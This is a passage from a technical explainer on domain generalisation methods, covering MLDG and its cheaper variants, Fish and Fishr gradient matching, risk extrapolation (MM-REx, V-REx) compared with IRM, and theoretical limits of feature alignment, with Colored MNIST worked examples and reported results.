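MLDG can also favour a spurious feature if it predicts the label in the same direction in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, colour does this with 80% accuracy in one training domain and 90% in the other. For a logistic model with one weight for shape and one for colour, both starting at zero, and with the features and label coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the gradients are $(-0.25,-0.30)$ in the first domain and $(-0.25,-0.40)$ in the second. Their dot product is about 0.18, of which colour contributes 0.12.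 A virtual step towards using colour in one domain therefore reduces the loss in the other, so MLDG initially encourages it. The gradients conflict only later in training, over how large the colour weight should be.

### Second derivatives and cheaper versions

The last part of a training step needs the gradient of $G(\theta')$ with respect to the original $\theta$, and $\theta'$ itself contains a gradient. Differentiating it brings in the Hessian $H_F$, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020), which applies the same kind of training to programs that translate questions into database queries, writes out the full gradient:

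$$F'(\theta)+\beta\,\big(I-\alpha H_F(\theta)\big)\,G'(\theta').$$

Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the whole matrix, but it has to backpropagate through the earlier backpropagation. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 3,000 training iterations of a mid-sized image network took 49.8 minutes with MLDG, compared with 11.0 for pooled training and 11.4 for DANN.

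The usual remedy is to treat the virtual step as a constant when differentiating, which removes the Hessian and leaves $F'(\theta)+\beta G'(\theta')$. This keeps part of the reward for agreement, because the held-out gradient is still measured at $\theta'$ rather than $\theta$. Expanding that gradient gives $G'(\theta)-\alpha H_G F'(\theta)$. The full method has a second correction, $-\alpha H_F G'(\theta)$. If $\beta=1$ and two domains take each role equally often, the two corrections are the same on average, so the first-order version keeps half of the reward.

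This matters for interpreting later comparisons because many use Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020), the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built. According to *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of predictions in intensive care, DomainBed's MLDG is a first-order approximation, used to save computation. DomainBed's README lists MLDG among its algorithms and mentions no problem with it.

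Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement*, adapted the DomainBed code. In their copy, the only MLDG-specific setting that a search can vary is $\beta$, with a default of 1 and a search range from 0.1 to 10. $\alpha$ has no separate setting, although it also determines the strength of the reward. The copy also contains a helper function that shuffles the domains into a ring and pairs each with the next. An MLDG step built on these pairs takes its virtual step on a single domain, whereas the original algorithm pools all the meta-train domains. A poor score for such a version is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against the full objective than against a low-compute form of MLDG with limited tuning.

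### The original experiments

Li and colleagues first tested MLDG on an artificial problem with two classes of points in a plane. They made nine domains, each with a class boundary that follows a different curve away from the same diagonal line. A small network trained on the pooled data from eight of them learned a boundary with a bend in one corner, while MLDG and both variants produced nearly straight boundaries. The result illustrates the intended effect, but the problem was built so that a straight line is the right answer, and the researchers compared the boundaries by eye.

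The main test used AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet, and PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven categories and four styles. PACS later became part of DomainBed. Each row of the table gives the accuracy on one style after training on the other three.

| Hidden style | Pooled training | MLDG with $\alpha=0$ | MLDG | MLDG-GC | MLDG-GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 64.91% | 64.37% | 66.23% | 64.71% | 63.64% |
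| Cartoon | 64.28% | 65.39% | 66.88% | 65.30% | 63.47% |
| Photo | 86.67% | 86.67% | 88.00% | 86.79% | 87.88% |
| Sketch | 53.08% | 55.29% | 58.96% | 56.92% | 54.94% |
| Average | 67.24% | 67.93% | 70.01% | 68.43% | 67.48% |

MLDG's average accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than that of pooled training and 0.8 points higher than that of the best earlier method. More than half of the gain over pooled training came from sketches. Applying MLDG only to the last, fully connected layers gave an average accuracy of 68.89%, so applying it to the earlier layers too seemed to help.

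The column for $\alpha=0$ is the most informative. Without a virtual step, the objective is just a sum of losses on the training domains, which differs from pooled training only in how it weights the domains and in the total size of the loss. The average falls back to 67.93% without this step, so Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of MLDG comes from it. But the same column shows that accuracy on sketches can rise by 2.2 points without meta-learning. The paper gives a single figure for each hidden style, without error bars or the number of repetitions, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 2.1-point average gain is chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who repeated their runs and tuned every method alike, later found no method that beat ERM by more than one point.

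Another reason for caution is that $\alpha$ was only 0.0005 in these experiments, with $\beta=1$. At this setting, a dot product of 1 changes the objective by only 0.0005, so the reward can matter only if the gradients are large.

Li and colleagues repeated each reinforcement learning experiment ten times. In Cart-Pole, a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. They created nine domains with different pole lengths, trained on six and tested on the other three. In a second version, both pole length and cart mass varied. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to get over a hill, and hill height differs between domains. A run counts as a failure after 20,000 steps and is excluded from the average number of steps.

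| Training method | Cart-Pole, length varies (points) | Cart-Pole, length and mass vary (points) | Mountain Car, failures | Mountain Car, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random domain | 133.7 | 98.2 | 55% | 191 |
| Pooled training | 97.4 | 144.2 | 5% | 141 |
| MLDG | 165.3 | 170.8 | 5% | 126 |
| MLDG-GC | 129.6 | 147.8 | 0% | 312 |
| MLDG-GN | 175.3 | 165.0 | 100% | none finished |

Plain MLDG did better than pooled training in all three settings. The comparison in the first column is less certain than it looks, because the pooled result varied between repetitions, with a reported spread of 73.5 points around an average of 97.4. Training on one random domain also beat pooled training there, possibly because a policy that compromises between very different poles balances none of them well.

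The variants performed inconsistently across tasks. MLDG-GN was the best method in one version of Cart-Pole but failed every run of Mountain Car, while MLDG-GC never failed in Mountain Car but needed more than twice as many steps as pooled training. MLDG-GC, the variant that rewards agreement between gradients most directly, did worse than the original MLDG on PACS and in every reinforcement learning comparison except the failure rate. This suggests that gradient agreement does not fully explain MLDG's success.

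### Sequential MLDG

Plain MLDG pools the meta-train domains before its virtual step, so it ignores the differences among them. The sequential version puts the domains in a random order. It computes the loss on the first, takes a virtual step, adds the loss on the second, takes a virtual step on the sum so far, and continues to the last. With three domains, the expansion contains a dot product for each of the three pairs in every update. Three domains also have six possible orders, compared with three ways of holding out one domain.

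Li and colleagues then derived a fast form of the sequential method that needs no virtual loss. A copy of the network takes one gradient step on each domain in turn, and the real parameters move part of the way towards where the copy ended up. On average, taking the steps in sequence produces the same half-strength reward for agreement as above. Training took 11.04 minutes, compared with 10.98 for pooled training.

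Over 20 runs on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, average accuracy was 71.2% for pooled training, 72.3% for MLDG, 72.8% for the fast version and 73.5% for the sequential version. On recognising actions from a new camera angle, also over 20 runs, the figures in the same order were 92.2%, 91.9%, 92.7% and 92.8%. The fast and sequential versions beat pooled training on both tasks, by about two points at most, while plain MLDG beat it only on VLCS.

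Li and colleagues also tested whether MLDG hides the domain, as DANN does. They trained a network to recognise domains, then trained it to recognise objects instead and tracked its domain classifier's loss. The loss rose more with MLDG than with pooled training, which they interpreted as a sign of more domain-invariant features. However, as with DANN, a domain classifier can fail because it has not adapted to changes in the features, even when they still reveal the domain.

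### Fish and Fishr

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, put the reward for agreement directly into the objective. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the risk on domain $e$. With $m$ training domains, they minimise

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)-\lambda\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j.$$

The objective does not split the domains into meta-train and meta-test, and $\lambda$ controls the reward separately from any step size. Optimising this objective directly again needs second derivatives, so the Fish algorithm approximates it. Fish trains a copy of the network on each domain in turn, in random order, and then moves the real parameters towards the copy. Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is the same loop as the fast version of sequential MLDG. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) likewise describes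 MLDG as conceptually similar to Fish.

In a small linear problem, one feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain, while other features reach 97% in a single training domain but are useless in the test domain. ERM scored 97% in training and 57% in testing. Direct optimisation and Fish each scored 93% in both training and testing.

To test whether the domain labels matter, Shi and colleagues also ran Fish on randomly mixed groups of examples, so that it still rewarded agreement between batches but not between domains. CdSprites is an artificial dataset of squares and ovals. Each of its ten training domains has its own colour for each shape, and the test colours are random.

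| Dataset | ERM | Fish, random groups | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CdSprites, 10 domains | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome (household objects in four styles) | 66.5% | 66.5% | 68.6% |

Grouping by domain raised the score on CdSprites from chance to perfect. ERM reached 95% once there were 40 or more domains, presumably because memorising so many colours becomes harder than learning the two shapes. On the real images, Fish beat ERM by two points on OfficeHome and by a negligible 0.1 on VLCS, and the two tied on PACS.

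Other methods compare the same average gradients in different ways. Inter-gradient alignment (IGA) penalises differences between the domains' gradients, and AND-mask updates a parameter only if most domains agree on the sign of the change. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, object that averages discard the disagreement among examples within a domain. For example, a parameter might have gradients of 0.9 and 1.1 on two examples from one domain, and $-1$ and 3 on two from another. Both averages are 1, so Fish treats the domains as identical, yet the variances are 0.02 and 8. Fishr adds a penalty on the differences between these variances:

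$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2,$$

where $v_e$ lists the variance of each parameter's gradient in domain $e$ and $\bar v$ is the average over domains. To save time, the researchers usually compute it only for the final classifier. The gradient variance approximates the diagonal of the Hessian, so equal variances mean that the loss has a similar curvature in every domain. A small change to the parameters is then less likely to be harmless in one domain and damaging in another. Ramé and colleagues reported that Fishr beat ERM on all five of DomainBed's real-image datasets.

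*Moment Alignment* (2025) presents IRM, gradient matching and Hessian matching as special cases of one theory, and proposes a method that matches first and second derivatives together. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026) builds on first-order MLDG to detect faked speech. It criticises MLDG for following a single path in each update without accounting for how the loss behaves near that path.

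Fishr is also directly connected to risk extrapolation. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for a bias in the last layer is the predicted probability minus the true label. When these gradients average to zero in a domain, their variance is the model's mean squared error there. For these biases, the Fishr penalty therefore compares the domains' errors, just as REx compares their risks.

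## How risk extrapolation (REx) works

REx trains a model to have a low average risk and similar risks in all the training domains. It extends group DRO, which minimises the risk in the worst training domain.

### From mixtures to extrapolation

If a new domain is a mixture of training domains, say 30% of one and 70% of another, a model's risk there is $0.3R_1+0.7R_2$, because an expected loss is an average over examples. If the weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst domain:

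$$\max_{\lambda}\,\big(\lambda_1R_1+\dots+\lambda_mR_m\big)=\max_e R_e.$$

Group DRO therefore guards against every mixture of the training domains, but not against a domain outside that range. Krueger and colleagues extend the range by allowing negative weights, though all the weights must still add up to 1. For example, if 10% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 20% at another, weights of −1 and 2 describe a hospital where 30% do. REx assumes that a new domain differs from the training domains in the same ways as they differ from each other, though possibly by more. Like DANN and MLDG, it gives no protection against a kind of change that never occurs between the training domains.

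Some weighted combinations of the training domains describe impossible domains. If a certain kind of X-ray makes up 10% of one domain and 40% of another, giving those domains weights of 2 and −1 produces a share of −20%. The weighted sum of risks is easy to compute, but it is not the risk on any real population. It can also be harder to minimise, because subtracting one convex function from another can give a function that is not convex.

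### MM-REx and V-REx

Minimax REx, or MM-REx, sets a lower limit $\lambda_{\min}$ on the weights, which still add up to 1, and minimises the worst case:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}=\max_{\text{all }\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\big(\lambda_1R_1+\dots+\lambda_mR_m\big)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\big(R_1+\dots+R_m\big).$$

The second form follows because the worst case gives every domain the minimum weight and adds all the remaining weight, $1-m\lambda_{\min}$, to the domain with the highest risk. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives group DRO, and $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ gives the plain average. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, any difference between the risks makes the objective grow without bound, so it stays finite only for models with equal risks across domains.

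Variance REx, or V-REx, penalises the differences directly:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}=\sum_{e=1}^mR_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m(R_e-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. The weight $\beta$ is again a new quantity, unrelated to the $\beta$ of MLDG or the Ben-David bound. At $\beta=0$ the objective is ERM with equally weighted domains, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal.

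With two domains, the objectives differ only in how they measure the gap between the risks:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}=\tfrac12(R_1+R_2)+\big(\tfrac12-\lambda_{\min}\big)|R_1-R_2|,\qquad R_{\text{V-REx}}=R_1+R_2+\tfrac\beta4(R_1-R_2)^2.$$

The squared gap is easier to optimise. With $\lambda_{\min}=-10$, MM-REx multiplies the gradient of the worse domain by 11 and that of the better one by −10, and these multipliers swap abruptly when the other domain becomes the worse one. V-REx multiplies the gradient of domain $e$ by $1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R)$, which approaches 1 smoothly as the risks converge. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suspect this is because its gradients are smoother. They use MM-REx mainly to explain the idea.

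### Colour and shape in Colored MNIST

If we use error rates as risks, the colour rule has risks of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training domains of Colored MNIST, and the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both. The variance of the colour rule's risks is $0.05^2=0.0025$.

| Objective | Colour rule | Shape rule | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (sum of risks) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Colour |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.25 | Colour |
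| V-REx, $\beta=100$ | 0.55 | 0.50 | Shape |
| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | Shape |

V-REx gives the colour rule a score of $0.3+0.0025\beta$ and the shape rule a score of 0.5, so it selects the shape rule when $\beta$ exceeds 80. Some versions use the average risk instead of the sum, which would halve this threshold. Values of $\beta$ from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

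The MM-REx objective for the colour rule is $0.2-0.1\lambda_{\min}$, which is higher than the objective for shape once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −0.5. At exactly −0.5, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which describe a domain where colour is right 75% of the time, as often as shape. Mixtures with non-negative weights cannot make shape the better rule, because colour is right on 80–90% of the images in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under some technical conditions, a solution of group DRO is also a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks with no negative weights.

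The test domain is an extrapolation of the training domains, with a weight of 8 on the domain where colour is right 80% of the time and −7 on the domain where it is right 90% of the time. Colour is therefore right 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10% of the time in the test domain. With the same weights, the colour rule's risk is 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, which matches its error rate in the test domain. The shape rule's risk remains 0.25.

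Switching from colour to shape raises the risk in both training domains, especially the easier one, where it rises from 0.1 to 0.25. V-REx can favour this switch because the 0.1 risk depends on a cue whose reliability varies. Under the colour rule, V-REx multiplies the easier domain's gradient by $1-0.05\beta$, which is negative when $\beta$ exceeds 20. At $\beta=80$ the multipliers are 5 for the harder domain and −3 for the easier one, so training increases the loss on the easier one. In Krueger and colleagues' networks, $\beta=100$ gave the lowest worst-case training risk, so group DRO would favour that solution. Larger penalties raised the training risks further but reduced the use of colour.

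### How strong the penalty should be, and when to apply it

A real network does not have to choose between the two rules, because it can give each cue a weight. Take a linear predictor trained with squared error, with labels and features coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and fix its shape weight at 0.5. The colour weight that minimises the V-REx objective is then

$$\frac{2.1}{4+0.045\beta}.$$

This is 0.53 for $\beta=0$, 0.25 for $\beta=100$ and 0.04 for $\beta=1000$, but it never reaches zero, because a small colour weight $c$ reduces the training loss in proportion to $c$, while the penalty grows only in proportion to $c^2$. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive the same behaviour for a simple model whose coefficients are products of two parameters. They predict that V-REx shrinks a spurious feature gradually and leaves some of it at any finite penalty, while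 group DRO may stop shrinking it at a fixed level. Their experiments with small networks agreed with these predictions. A very large $\beta$ is not a safe remedy, because strong penalties damaged the stable features sooner in their experiments with few samples per domain.

The timing of the penalty also matters. A model that always gives the same answer can have equal risks in every domain, so a strong penalty at the start of training pushes the network towards such a model before it has learned anything useful. If the penalty comes too late, the network may already have memorised the training data. All its risks are then close to zero, so their variance is too, even if the network relies on colour. Krueger and colleagues got the best results on Colored MNIST by increasing the penalty after about 100 epochs, or passes through the data, around when the network began to overfit. They suggest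 increasing the penalty when overfitting starts, but they derived this advice from Colored MNIST and had not tested it on another dataset.

### Equal risks under covariate shift

REx can also help when only the input distribution changes and the model is too limited to do well on every input. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to call inputs "costly" or "cheap" but cannot tell them apart, so it can only choose the probability $p$ of answering "costly". Suppose that missing a costly input costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1. If a fraction $q$ of inputs are costly, the risk is

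$$3q(1-p)+(1-q)p.$$

Let $q$ be 10% in one training domain and 20% in the other. ERM and group DRO both choose $p=0$, with training risks of 0.3 and 0.6, but the risk rises to 3 in a domain where every input is costly. The risks are equal only at $p=0.75$, where the risk is 0.75 for every value of $q$. REx with a strong enough penalty therefore has a higher risk in both training domains, but the lowest possible worst-case risk over all values of $q$. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely such extreme domains are.

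### When equal risks identify causes

Krueger and colleagues also proved two theorems about when REx recovers the causal mechanism of the label, the rule by which its direct causes and random noise determine it. In both theorems, REx means choosing the lowest-risk predictor among those whose risks are exactly equal. The theorems share three assumptions:

1. The inputs include all direct causes of the label.
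2. The domains result from interventions on the inputs, such as setting one of them to a fixed value, which leave the label's own mechanism unchanged.
3. The label is equally noisy for every input, so the best possible prediction has the same expected loss everywhere.

The first theorem covers linear models with normally distributed noise and squared error. If the domains include three distinct interventions on each input variable, each setting it to a different value, then equal risks force the model to learn the true causal coefficients. To see why, suppose some coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs concerned, take one that does not influence any of the others, and let $\alpha\neq0$ be the error in its coefficient. When an intervention sets this input to $x$, the model's prediction error is $\alpha x+r$, where the distribution of $r$ does not depend on $x$. The risk is

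$$\alpha^2x^2+2\alpha x\,\mathbb{E}[r]+\mathbb{E}[r^2].$$

A quadratic function takes the same value at no more than two points, so three interventions cannot all give the same risk unless $\alpha=0$. With three interventions per input, a model with 10 inputs would need 30 domains, far more than most datasets have.

The second theorem applies to models of any form, but requires equal risks under every intervention on the inputs. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Under these conditions, the predictor must output the true distribution of the label given its causes. The causal mechanism has equal risks because the noise is the same everywhere. Any other predictor differs from it at some input $x$ and has a higher risk in the domain where an intervention always sets the input to $x$. Krueger and colleagues offer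 this theorem only for insight, since it requires infinitely many domains.

Later work needs far fewer domains in the linear case. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, study what amounts to MM-REx with squared error. In their setting, each domain adds its own random disturbance to the inputs. Two domains are enough to identify the causal coefficients, however many inputs there are, if the disturbance is stronger in one domain than in the other in every direction. The difference between the two risks is then a positive quadratic function of the error in the coefficients, so it is zero only when every coefficient is right. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the distance between the MM-REx solution and the causal coefficients shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/|\lambda_{\min}|$. The result allows hidden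 variables that affect both the inputs and the label, and they also show that gradient methods can find the solution even though the objective is not convex. They still assume that the noise in the label has the same variance in every domain.

### Equal risk and IRM's equal classifier

IRM requires the same classifier to be optimal in every domain, whether or not the risks are equal. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem in each domain for every representation considered. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

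$$\min_f\;\sum_{e=1}^m\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R_e(w\cdot f)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $f$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. If the output already has the best scale for domain $e$, a small change in $w$ can't reduce the risk, so the gradient is zero. Fixing $w$ at 1 stops the model from making the penalty vanish by shrinking its features and enlarging $w$, which would leave every prediction unchanged.

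Again with squared error and labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the best scale for a colour-only predictor on Colored MNIST is 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second. At a compromise of 0.7, the gradients are 0.14 and −0.14, so IRMv1 penalises the predictor. The best scale for a shape-only predictor is 0.5 in both domains, and both gradients are zero at that scale.

REx and IRM can therefore both favour shape, but they behave differently when only the input distribution changes. The same $P(Y\mid X)$ is then optimal everywhere, so the full input already meets IRM's condition and IRM gives no reason to depart from ERM. REx still responds to any difference in risk, and it did better than IRM in Krueger and colleagues' tests on versions of Colored MNIST with added covariate shift.

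A spurious predictor can also satisfy both conditions. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and two spurious features have averages of 3 and 1 for positive examples in the first domain, and 1 and 3 in the second. For negative examples the signs are reversed, and the noise is the same in both domains. The sum of the two features averages 4 for positive examples and −4 for negative ones in both domains. A classifier based on this sum has the same risk in both, so the V-REx penalty is zero for every $\beta$, but the classifier fails in a new domain where the averages for positive examples are −3 and −1. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a general result of this kind when there are no more training domains than spurious features.

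### When one domain is noisier than another

Equal risk is the wrong goal if even the best model must make more errors in one domain than in another. For example, suppose the label noise in the second training domain of Colored MNIST were 15% instead of 25%. The shape rule's risks would be 0.25 and 0.15, while the colour rule's would stay at 0.2 and 0.1. Both gaps are 0.1, so the two rules receive the same penalty and REx prefers colour at every value of $\beta$ or $\lambda_{\min}$. IRM does not solve this case either, because the probability that a high digit has label 1 changes from 75% to 85%.

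IRM does have an advantage when the noise changes in size but not in its average. Krueger and colleagues analyse a regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent and average zero, with variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

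If only $\sigma_2^2$ differs between domains, equal risks require $b=0$. The lowest risk then comes from $a=1$, which is the causal rule. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ differs, equal risks require $b=1$ and the lowest risk comes from $a=0$, so REx predicts $Y$ entirely from its effect. With $\sigma_1^2=\sigma_2^2=1$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ equal to 1 in one domain and 2 in the other, the causal rule has risks of 1 and 2, while the REx rule has a risk of 1 in both. But the REx rule's risk rises to 10 in a new domain where $\sigma_2^2=10$, whereas the causal rule's risk does not depend on $\sigma_2^2$. The causal rule satisfies IRM's condition because the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both training domains, whereas the best coefficient for $X_2$ alone is 2/3 in one and 3/4 in the other.

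Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for differences in noise between domains by subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk, such as the variance of $Y$ in that domain. This did not solve the problem, and it made results worse in tasks where the noise was equal across domains. The variance of $Y$ depends on how much its causes vary as well as on the noise, so subtracting it can remove too much.

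### Later objectives based on risks

*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie et al., 2020) replaces the variance in V-REx with the standard deviation, so the objective is the average risk plus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the risks. This equals the worst-case weighted risk over all sets of weights, including negative ones, within a distance, set by $\lambda$, of equal weights. On Colored MNIST, the objective is lower for a model that uses shape than for one that uses colour once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. This threshold corresponds to the weights of 1.5 and −0.5 found above for MM-REx. Xie et al. describe their method as equivalent to MM-REx. This is exact with two domains, but with more, the value of $\lambda$ that makes the objectives match depends on the model's risks, so the two methods can choose different models.

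Two domains can also have the same average risk but different distributions of losses. For example, the average is 0.5 if every example has a loss of 0.5, or if half the losses are 0 and half are 1. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) therefore matches the whole distribution of losses, using MMD. MMD is easier to estimate here than in feature matching because each loss is a single number, whereas a representation may have thousands of dimensions.

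To save time, Nguyen and colleagues compare only the domain with the highest average loss against all the domains pooled. On DomainNet, a benchmark of 586,575 images in six styles, this cut training time from 9,854 to 7,749 seconds compared with matching every domain to the pool. Estimating a whole distribution takes more examples per step than estimating an average, and the method worked better with larger batches. The stricter condition also penalises a perfect model when one domain is noisier than the others, because the model's loss distributions then differ between domains.

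For linear models with two training domains, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*) instead look for the coefficients at which a small change would affect both risks equally, and penalise distance from them. Their objective equals the worst-case risk over a precisely defined set of unseen domains, and the proof requires only that the data have finite variances. A constant gap between the risks does not affect the penalty, so unequal label noise does no harm if it is unrelated to the inputs. In the regression problem above, however, the noise in $Y$ also enters $X_2$, and a strong penalty again leads to $a=0$ and $b=1$. Berarducci and colleagues therefore treat robust prediction and causal discovery as separate goals, and allow a causal interpretation only under further assumptions.

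The original variance penalty also remains in use. *RMBRec* (2026), a method for recommending items based on several kinds of user behaviour, treats each kind as a domain. The V-REx penalty gave better overall results there than two versions of IRM.

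## What theory says about when these methods can beat ERM

If all the training hospitals are identical and a new one is very different, no method can learn from the training data how to handle the new one. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) uses this example to show why a guarantee has to depend on how informative the training domains are.

Many of the proofs below give an upper bound on the error in a new domain. Lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the error, so these proofs explain why a method might work but do not show that it beats ERM. It is easier to prove that a method can fail, because one counterexample refutes a general guarantee.

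### Matching features when label proportions differ

DANN trains its features to have the same distribution in every domain. Suppose it succeeds completely for Mount Sinai and NIH, where 34% and 1.2% of the X-rays show pneumonia. A classifier that sees only these features must diagnose pneumonia in the same share of patients at both hospitals. Its error rate at each hospital is at least the difference between that share and the true one, so the two error rates add up to at least 32.8 percentage points. A rule that never diagnoses pneumonia has a total of 35.2, so a classifier using perfectly matched features can improve on that total by at most 2.4 points.

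Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version that also covers partial matching. They measure differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $Y_S,Y_T$ be the labels in the two domains and $Z_S,Z_T$ the features. If the labels differ at least as much as the features, then

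$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions cannot differ more between domains than the features do.
2. Within a domain, the distance between the predicted and true label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two label distributions is at most $d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)+\sqrt{R_S}+\sqrt{R_T}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

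The label distance between the two hospitals is about 0.40, so the total error is at least 8% if the features match perfectly and at least 2% if the feature distance is 0.2. The simpler argument above gives a much higher minimum for perfect matching, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest possible.

The theorem assumes two classes and a label that the input fully determines. It applies to any method that matches overall feature distributions, whether with a domain classifier, MMD or CORAL. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a 2020 paper that restates the bound, calls such methods fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ between domains. Better matching then raises the lowest possible error, but not necessarily the actual error, which may already be above that minimum.

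In domain adaptation, the extra error can fall entirely on the target domain, where there are no labels to measure it. In domain generalisation, the bound applies to every pair of training domains, so the error appears in the training loss, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much of it DANN incurs. Class-conditional DANN avoids the problem because it allows the overall feature distribution to change with the class proportions.

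Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers between digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theorem, but overfitting to the source could produce a similar pattern.

### Perfect matching with total error

When both domains have the same label proportions, the bound is zero, but matching can still fail completely. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number $x$. In the source domain, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when $x>-\tfrac12$. In the target domain, $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when $x<\tfrac32$. Half of each domain has label 1. A rule that predicts 1 when $x$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ is always correct in both domains.

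Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The features $z$ are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so the match is perfect. But a source input of −0.2 and a target input of 1.8 both become 0.8, and the first has label 1 while the second has label 0. The same conflict occurs at every value of $z$:

| Feature value | Source label | Target label |
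|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Above ½ | 1 | 0 |

Any classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one of the two domains for each $z$, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets every target input wrong. In the Ben-David bound, these features reduce the divergence to 0 but raise the error of the best joint classifier from 0 to 1.

A feature extractor that replaced each target input by $2-x$ would have matched the features just as well and made the labels agree. DANN's objective uses no target labels and is zero for both extractors, so minimising it can select either one. The original domains differ only by covariate shift, since a single rule labels all their inputs correctly, but the first extractor turns this into concept shift.

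With several labelled training domains, the label loss would rule out such a conflict between any two of them, but not between the training domains and a new one.

### When alignment can help in a new domain

Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, asked whether matching the training domains to each other has any justification when the target domain is missing. They apply the Ben-David bound to each training domain and average the results with fixed weights $\pi_e$ that add up to 1. A triangle inequality then introduces a set $\mathcal{O}$ of reference distributions:

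$$R_T(h)\le\sum_e\pi_e\big(R_e(h)+\beta_e\big)+\tfrac12\min_{Q\in\mathcal{O}}d(Q,P_T)+\tfrac12\max_{i,j}d(P_i,P_j).$$

Here $d$ is the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence, and $\beta_e$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for domain $e$ and the new domain. A distribution belongs in $\mathcal{O}$ if its weighted average distance from the training domains is no larger than the largest distance between two of them. All mixtures of the training domains qualify, and so do some other distributions. For example, if one training domain is uniform on $[0, 2]$, another is uniform on $[2, 4]$, and the classifiers are simple thresholds, then the uniform distribution on $[1, 3]$ qualifies, although it is not a mixture of the two.

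DANN reduces the last term, the largest difference between training domains. If the new domain stays in the reference set and every $\beta_e$ stays small, the bound approaches the average training risk. This is the best theoretical argument for using DANN without target data. Sicilia and colleagues assume that the $\beta_e$ stay small, although the example above shows that they can grow.

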